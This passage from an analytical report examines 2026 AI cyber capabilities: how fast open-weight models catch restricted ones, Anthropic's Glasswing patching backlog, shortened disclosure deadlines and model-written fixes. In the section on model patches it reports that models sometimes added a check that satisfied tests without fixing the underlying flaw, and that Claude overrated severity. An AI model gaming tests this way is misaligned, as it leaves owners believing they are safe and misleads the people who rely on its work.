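| Basis | From restricted release | From general release |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for open-weight models of 2025 | 6–10 months | 4–8 months |
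| AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months | 2–5 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months | 4–5 months |
| Anthropic's forecast of 2 June | 8–14 months | 6–12 months |
| K3.1 Pro's weights | 7 months | 5 months |

Seven months is probably slightly too long an estimate of the lag for the ability that Anthropic first restricted. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which according to Epoch AI was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests, and GLM-5.3 had already come close to Mythos Preview by about September. If GLM-5.3 is used as the endpoint, the lag is about five months from the restricted release and three months from the general release.

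The weights of K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model of this kind, came out about a month before the start of the range Anthropic had forecast in June. But the forecast concerned many companies, not just one, and it runs until June 2027, so it is too early to judge it fully.

Few defenders got the full seven-month head start. The organisations that joined Project Glasswing on 2 June had about five months. Security professionals who could not apply until Anthropic opened its three access tiers on 6 October had at most 29 days before Moonshot's deadline. Slow vetting uses up much of defenders' head start, even if it keeps every attacker out.

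OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so a lag of four to seven months would put a comparable open-weight model roughly between January and early April 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. But AISI's estimates rest on only a few models, and a developer may decide not to publish the weights. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk.

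### Theft and copied answers

All these figures measure how long published models take to catch up. A group that steals a restricted model's weights doesn't have to wait for that, and it would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The measured lag would then stay the same even though one attacker, perhaps the most capable, already had the restricted model.

Distillation could shorten the lag for everyone. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on "capabilities extracted from American models". If so, withholding a model from the public slows imitators as well as misusers, because imitators can't collect answers from a model they can't use. Releasing it with a good cyber filter gives up part of that benefit, since imitators can still copy its programming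 answers and probably gain some hacking skill from them.

### Whether it matters that the closed models stay ahead

By the time K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, the best closed models were well ahead of both. In October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. As long as open-weight models lag, a defender with access to one of the best closed models can find flaws that an attacker with an open-weight model would miss.

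That helps only defenders who have access and use it. An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the target. A small company whose network resembles Doing Life became easier to attack in November, however good Astra is.

### Open weights as a defence

Defenders whom the access programmes reject or have not reached can also use open-weight models. They can run a model on their own machines without sending confidential code to an American company, and no provider can withdraw it during an emergency. Hugging Face did this with a Chinese model when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

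In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". He had reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little had changed in the month after its release. By 30 October, after a series of critical flaw disclosures that some people called "Black October", he largely stood by this claim but was nervous about it.

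The lack of a disaster after GLM-5.3's release is evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous such a release would have been in April, because nearly all the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched then. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, Glasswing's members had been searching their software for about five months. A month is also a short time for noticing attacks, since some intruders stay hidden longer.

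The case for open weights is weak in the first months after a sudden jump in ability and strongest once defenders have had time to use a restricted model, because by then the remaining restrictions mostly burden people who can't get access.

### Limits on Chinese models

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the chairs of two House committees want fewer American organisations to use them. Their report of 20 November compares the models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor among the companies the committees examined. The chairs recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

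Such a ban could protect American organisations from hidden faults in the models and from dependence on a foreign supplier. It would not lengthen the head start, because criminals do not need a federal contract to download K3.1 Pro. It could also take a tool away from a power company that had not got into an American access programme. The chairs want the United States to build competitive open-weight models, which would give that company an alternative. But attackers could get an American model with the same hacking ability just as easily.

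Chinese rules could have more effect on the supply of open-weight models. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and limiting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. If the final rules cover the published weights of general models, the next Kimi model might reach foreign attackers and defenders later, or not at all.

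## Whether defenders can repair software fast enough

A restricted release gives defenders a head start, but they gain only from the flaws they repair before it ends. In its first progress report on Project Glasswing, on 22 May, Anthropic wrote that security work used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, but now depends on how quickly they can check, report and patch the flaws AI finds.

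### From a finding to an installed fix

When a model's output identifies a possible flaw in an open-source program, someone first has to confirm that the flaw is real. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do much of this work. They reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a private report for the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers design and release a fix, and then the owner of every affected machine has to install it.

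Even confirming a flaw, the first step in repairing it, is slow compared with how fast a model finds more. When Claude found a flaw in Firefox, one Anthropic researcher reproduced it on a separate machine and two colleagues checked it again before the company reported it. By then, Anthropic says, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one first. This seems to have worked, since Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 bugs they sent to Firefox from Opus 4.6 were real. But many open-source projects, unlike Mozilla, have no paid engineers to handle such reports.

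Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for its open-source work. These were the totals on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any check |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | Real flaws and false alarms |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real flaws, even if already known or unlikely to get a fix |
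| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 through the firms and 3,225 directly from Anthropic, which may include false alarms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer answered |
| Patched | 629 | Fixes that maintainers released, whether or not anyone has installed them |

The largest queue is the first, with roughly 28,000 candidate flaws that had been neither reviewed by a firm nor reported directly. A second forms after confirmation, because Anthropic lacks the capacity to report every confirmed flaw. The third is with the maintainers, who had 4,458 reports without a fix. Hiring more people to check candidates would shorten the first queue but lengthen the third.

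### Fixes since April

In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found. In November, the share was still only 1.7% of the potential flaws found by all Claude models. This measure is harsh on maintainers because it includes flaws that nobody had reported to them. According to a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026), maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 findings Anthropic had reported by 22 May, or 6%. By November, the patched share of reported findings had doubled to 12%.

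Between those dates, maintainers released about 23 fixes a week while the number of reports grew by about 149 a week. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are false alarms and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce.

Serious flaws may get faster attention. In May, Anthropic said high- and critical-severity flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported by then. If the average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slowest repairs.

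Organisations that own the code they are repairing have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Security, which runs on a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. These organisations could change their own code without first reporting the flaw to a volunteer and waiting for an answer.

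### VulnCheck's review of the ledger

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 entries marked as fixed on 2 November, 15 more than in September. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that a further 4,866 had gone to maintainers. Anthropic had not answered his request for comment when the article appeared.

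*Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, compared the review with Anthropic's own totals and explained why the review counts so few fixes. The review's 217 fixes are only the entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic knows of 629 fixes in all. The 217 and the 4,866 add up to 5,083, almost exactly the number of findings Anthropic had reported, so about 400 of the 4,866 probably had a fix already.

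VulnCheck's figure understates the programme's productivity by a factor of about three. But VulnCheck's main complaint still holds after the correction, because maintainers had released fixes for only about one in eight reported findings.

### More than 100,000 new entries

Anthropic's reports account for a small share of the flaws defenders have to handle. CVE entries published in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck had counted 93,450 a few days earlier, and it credits Anthropic with finding 442 of them, or about 0.5%.

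Many CVE entries appear after the flaw has been fixed, so the surge partly reflects repairs that software makers have finished but owners still have to install. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume.

Microsoft can deliver many fixes in one update, so 1,400 fixes take its customers less than 1,400 times the work of one. A company that buys software from hundreds of suppliers has a harder time, because each supplier's updates may need separate testing. Every fix also gives attackers another change to study.

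### Shorter disclosure deadlines

AI models make it more likely that someone else will find a flaw while the software's maker is preparing a fix, and they help attackers work out an attack from the fix once it is public. In November, two of the most active finders of flaws responded, within days of each other, by shortening the deadlines they give software makers.

Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced the change at Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software. The team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. Anthropic published its new terms in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

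| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Old deadline | 90 days from the report | 90 days from the report |
| Old wait after a patch | 30 days | 45 days |
| New deadline | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others |
| New wait after a patch | None | 30 days |

Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, so that users had time to install the patch. Silvanovich argues that this wait now creates a "false sense of secrecy", because attackers can work out the details from the patch almost at once. Anthropic still waits before publishing details, to give users time to install patches.

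Anthropic's own Windows experiment partly supports each side. Mythos Preview turned eight of 21 patches into full exploits within hours, so keeping the details of those eight flaws secret would have achieved little. It failed to do so for the other 13, and a detailed write-up might have helped an attacker complete an exploit. As models improve, they will fail on fewer patches, which strengthens the case for Project Zero's rule.

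The software makers that Project Zero consulted objected to a sudden cut in the time allowed for repairs. They said it could expose flaws they had not yet fixed, push them to repair Project Zero's findings ahead of more serious ones from elsewhere, and lead makers with no hope of meeting the deadline to stop trying. Project Zero is therefore shortening the period in steps.

Whether a shorter disclosure deadline helps depends on how likely attackers are to find the same flaw and whether the maker fixes it faster. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of finding the flaw each month and the maker needs two months to fix it. Under a 90-day deadline, the chance that they find it before the fix is about 10%. Under a 30-day deadline, if the maker still takes two months, publication reveals the flaw to all attackers a month before the fix. If the shorter deadline gets the maker to finish in one month,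 the chance falls to 5%, a small gain given the risk of publishing before the fix. If attackers instead have a 50% chance each month, finishing a month sooner lowers the chance from 75% to 50%, and delaying publication offers much less protection because attackers will probably find the flaw anyway.

Nobody has published a good estimate of the chance that someone else will find the same flaw. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to over 1,600 in November, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. It counts a flaw as withdrawn if outsiders already knew about it. VulnCheck is therefore wrong to take the rise as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first.

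The new deadlines have exceptions. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives a maintainer who is making progress 14 more days, and it lets the company adjust the deadline for unusually complex repairs. The target is seven days for a flaw already under attack. Project Zero has dropped most of its exceptions, partly because it no longer has time to negotiate over each flaw.

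### Hashes as a promise to publish

While a flaw is secret, outsiders can't check that Anthropic found it. So the company publishes a hash of each report, which is a string of characters that a program calculates from the text. Changing one letter of the report would produce a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the report from the hash. When Anthropic later releases the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published.

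A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the report when it published the hash, but not that the flaw is serious or even real. It also doesn't ensure that the company will publish the report on time. In April, Carlini and colleagues promised to release the documents behind their hashes within 90 plus 45 days of reporting each flaw, once the disclosure process was complete. On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline in its policy and were still secret. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

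This delay may well have protected users, since publishing would have revealed unrepaired flaws to everyone. It also shows that a deadline puts little pressure on developers when the finder is reluctant to enforce it.

### How maintainers have coped

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. The company now tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch, and includes a suggested fix where it can.

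Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes OSS Scanner, which sends a model's reports to participating projects immediately, without waiting for human review. Anthropic acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities. At other projects, the reports would wait for maintainers instead of Anthropic's reviewers.

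Unreviewed reports can create a lot of work for maintainers, as they did for curl, the data-transfer program on which Mythos Preview had done poorly in the spring. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said on 6 November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, 19 of the 34 he had analysed were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a verdict.

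That is far below the 94.2% of findings that Anthropic lists as real, but the two figures cover different reports. Anthropic's figure includes only findings that an outside firm reviewed, about one candidate in six, and Anthropic counts a real bug as valid even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what a project will receive from an unreviewed scan.

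Models also tend to overrate the severity of the flaws they find. In a VulnCheck analysis quoted by KIberblick, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The models' ratings are therefore little help to a volunteer who wants to fix the worst flaws first. Anthropic also found in November that many of its reports duplicated one another, so some maintainers have received the same flaw more than once.

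On 26 October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws. People must now report these publicly, so the maintainers no longer have to handle minor problems in secret. But somebody could underrate a serious flaw and post it where attackers can read it.

Careful checking seems to help. KIberblick, which runs its own small AI search for flaws, checks every finding and gives maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects and says maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% for Anthropic. The sample is small and the site is judging its own work, but the difference suggests that maintainers fix a much larger share of flaws when they get a few solid reports.

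### Faster releases and automatic updates

Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, according to Xiao and colleagues. If fixes are finished at random times and go out with the next update, the average wait falls from about 15 days to three or four. That is well below the 19-day median in their study, but Mythos Preview needed less than an hour for its first Firefox exploit. To close the gap between publishing a fix and releasing it, Mozilla would have to keep the fix out of its public code until the update is ready, as React's developers did with their flaw in 2025.

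Automatic installation shortens the wait on each machine, as it does for Firefox and for Windows computers on Autopatch. It is less suited to servers that have to keep running because, as Axios points out, many fixes require downtime.

### Fixes written by models

If models can find flaws faster than people can repair them, the obvious remedy is to have models write the repairs too. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners already use the model to write repairs and to catch flaws before releasing new code.

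*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, provides the best evidence against relying on such patches. They asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, with the relaxed safeguards that verified defenders get, to repair six serious and complex flaws, including Copy Fail. A repair passed only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Few did. The models often blocked one route to the faulty code but left another open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause.

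An incomplete patch can be worse than a late one, because attackers can learn from it where to look while owners believe they are safe. But the sample was only six difficult flaws, newer models have since surpassed both of those tested, and the researchers work for 1Password, a security company. Their results are a good reason to have an engineer who knows the program review each patch, though they do not show that models are useless for the many simpler repairs.

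### Memory-safe languages

Preventing flaws would remove the need to patch them quickly. Much critical software is written in C or C++, which let a program read or write outside the memory it has set aside. Memory-safe languages such as Rust normally prevent this, and Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting the most important components in them.

Anthropic's list of published findings gives a rough idea of how much this could achieve. About two-thirds of its 95 or so CVE entries are memory errors of this kind. The rest include faulty login checks and mistakes in verifying certificates, which are possible in any language. The true share of memory errors is probably lower, because Anthropic's researchers looked for flaws that were easy to confirm.

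Memory-safe languages also have gaps, because they let programmers bypass the protection where code has to deal directly with hardware. The flaw that Mythos Preview found in software separating cloud customers' virtual machines was a memory error in code that bypassed the protection in this way. Rewriting a program can also introduce new errors, and it doesn't fix old copies that nobody replaces.

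### Systems that nobody can patch quickly

Some industrial controllers and medical devices will stay vulnerable for years. Their owners can put them on a separate network and allow connections only from the few machines that need them, so an attacker has to take over one of those machines first. Owners can also switch off unused functions. Anthropic similarly recommends stricter default settings, stronger login checks and full activity records because none of these depends on a particular patch arriving in time.

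Isolation protects a system only as well as it is configured, as the misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy range showed. Even so, it can slow an attacker enough for a security team to notice the attack.

Replacing an encryption method takes longer still. On 30 November, Anthropic published an attack that an internal Claude model had found on some forms of lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though it expects the attack to improve. If somebody broke one of these standards, both ends of every connection would have to support the replacement, so patching one machine would not be enough. NIST, the US standards agency, began its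 search for quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and published these two standards in 2024. Old methods can also stay in use for years after they are outdated. In 2015, some websites still accepted 1990s export encryption.

### Repair times against the head start

The table below makes a rough comparison for ordinary flaws. It adds the time a maker takes to release a fix to the time an owner takes to install it, then subtracts the total from three head starts. Each head start ends on 4 November, Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 43-day figure is Verizon's median time for fully repairing flaws that attackers were known to exploit.

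| Repair time | First Glasswing partners (211 days) | Partners from June (155 days) | Applicants from October (29 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days to fix + 43 to install = 133 | 78 days left | 22 days left | 104 days too late |
| 30 + 43 = 73 | 138 days left | 82 days left | 44 days too late |
| 14 + 7 = 21 | 190 days left | 134 days left | 8 days left |

The remaining days must cover finding and checking the flaw. The first partners had enough time even at the old pace, provided they found a flaw early and work on it started immediately. Defenders who could not apply until October had time only for the fastest repairs, and only if Anthropic approved their applications quickly.

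The table makes defenders look faster than they are, because it leaves out the time a report spends in a queue. It also uses a median, so half of the repairs take longer. Organisations did not fully repair most of the exploited flaws. Two days before Moonshot's deadline, seven in eight of the findings that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known fix.
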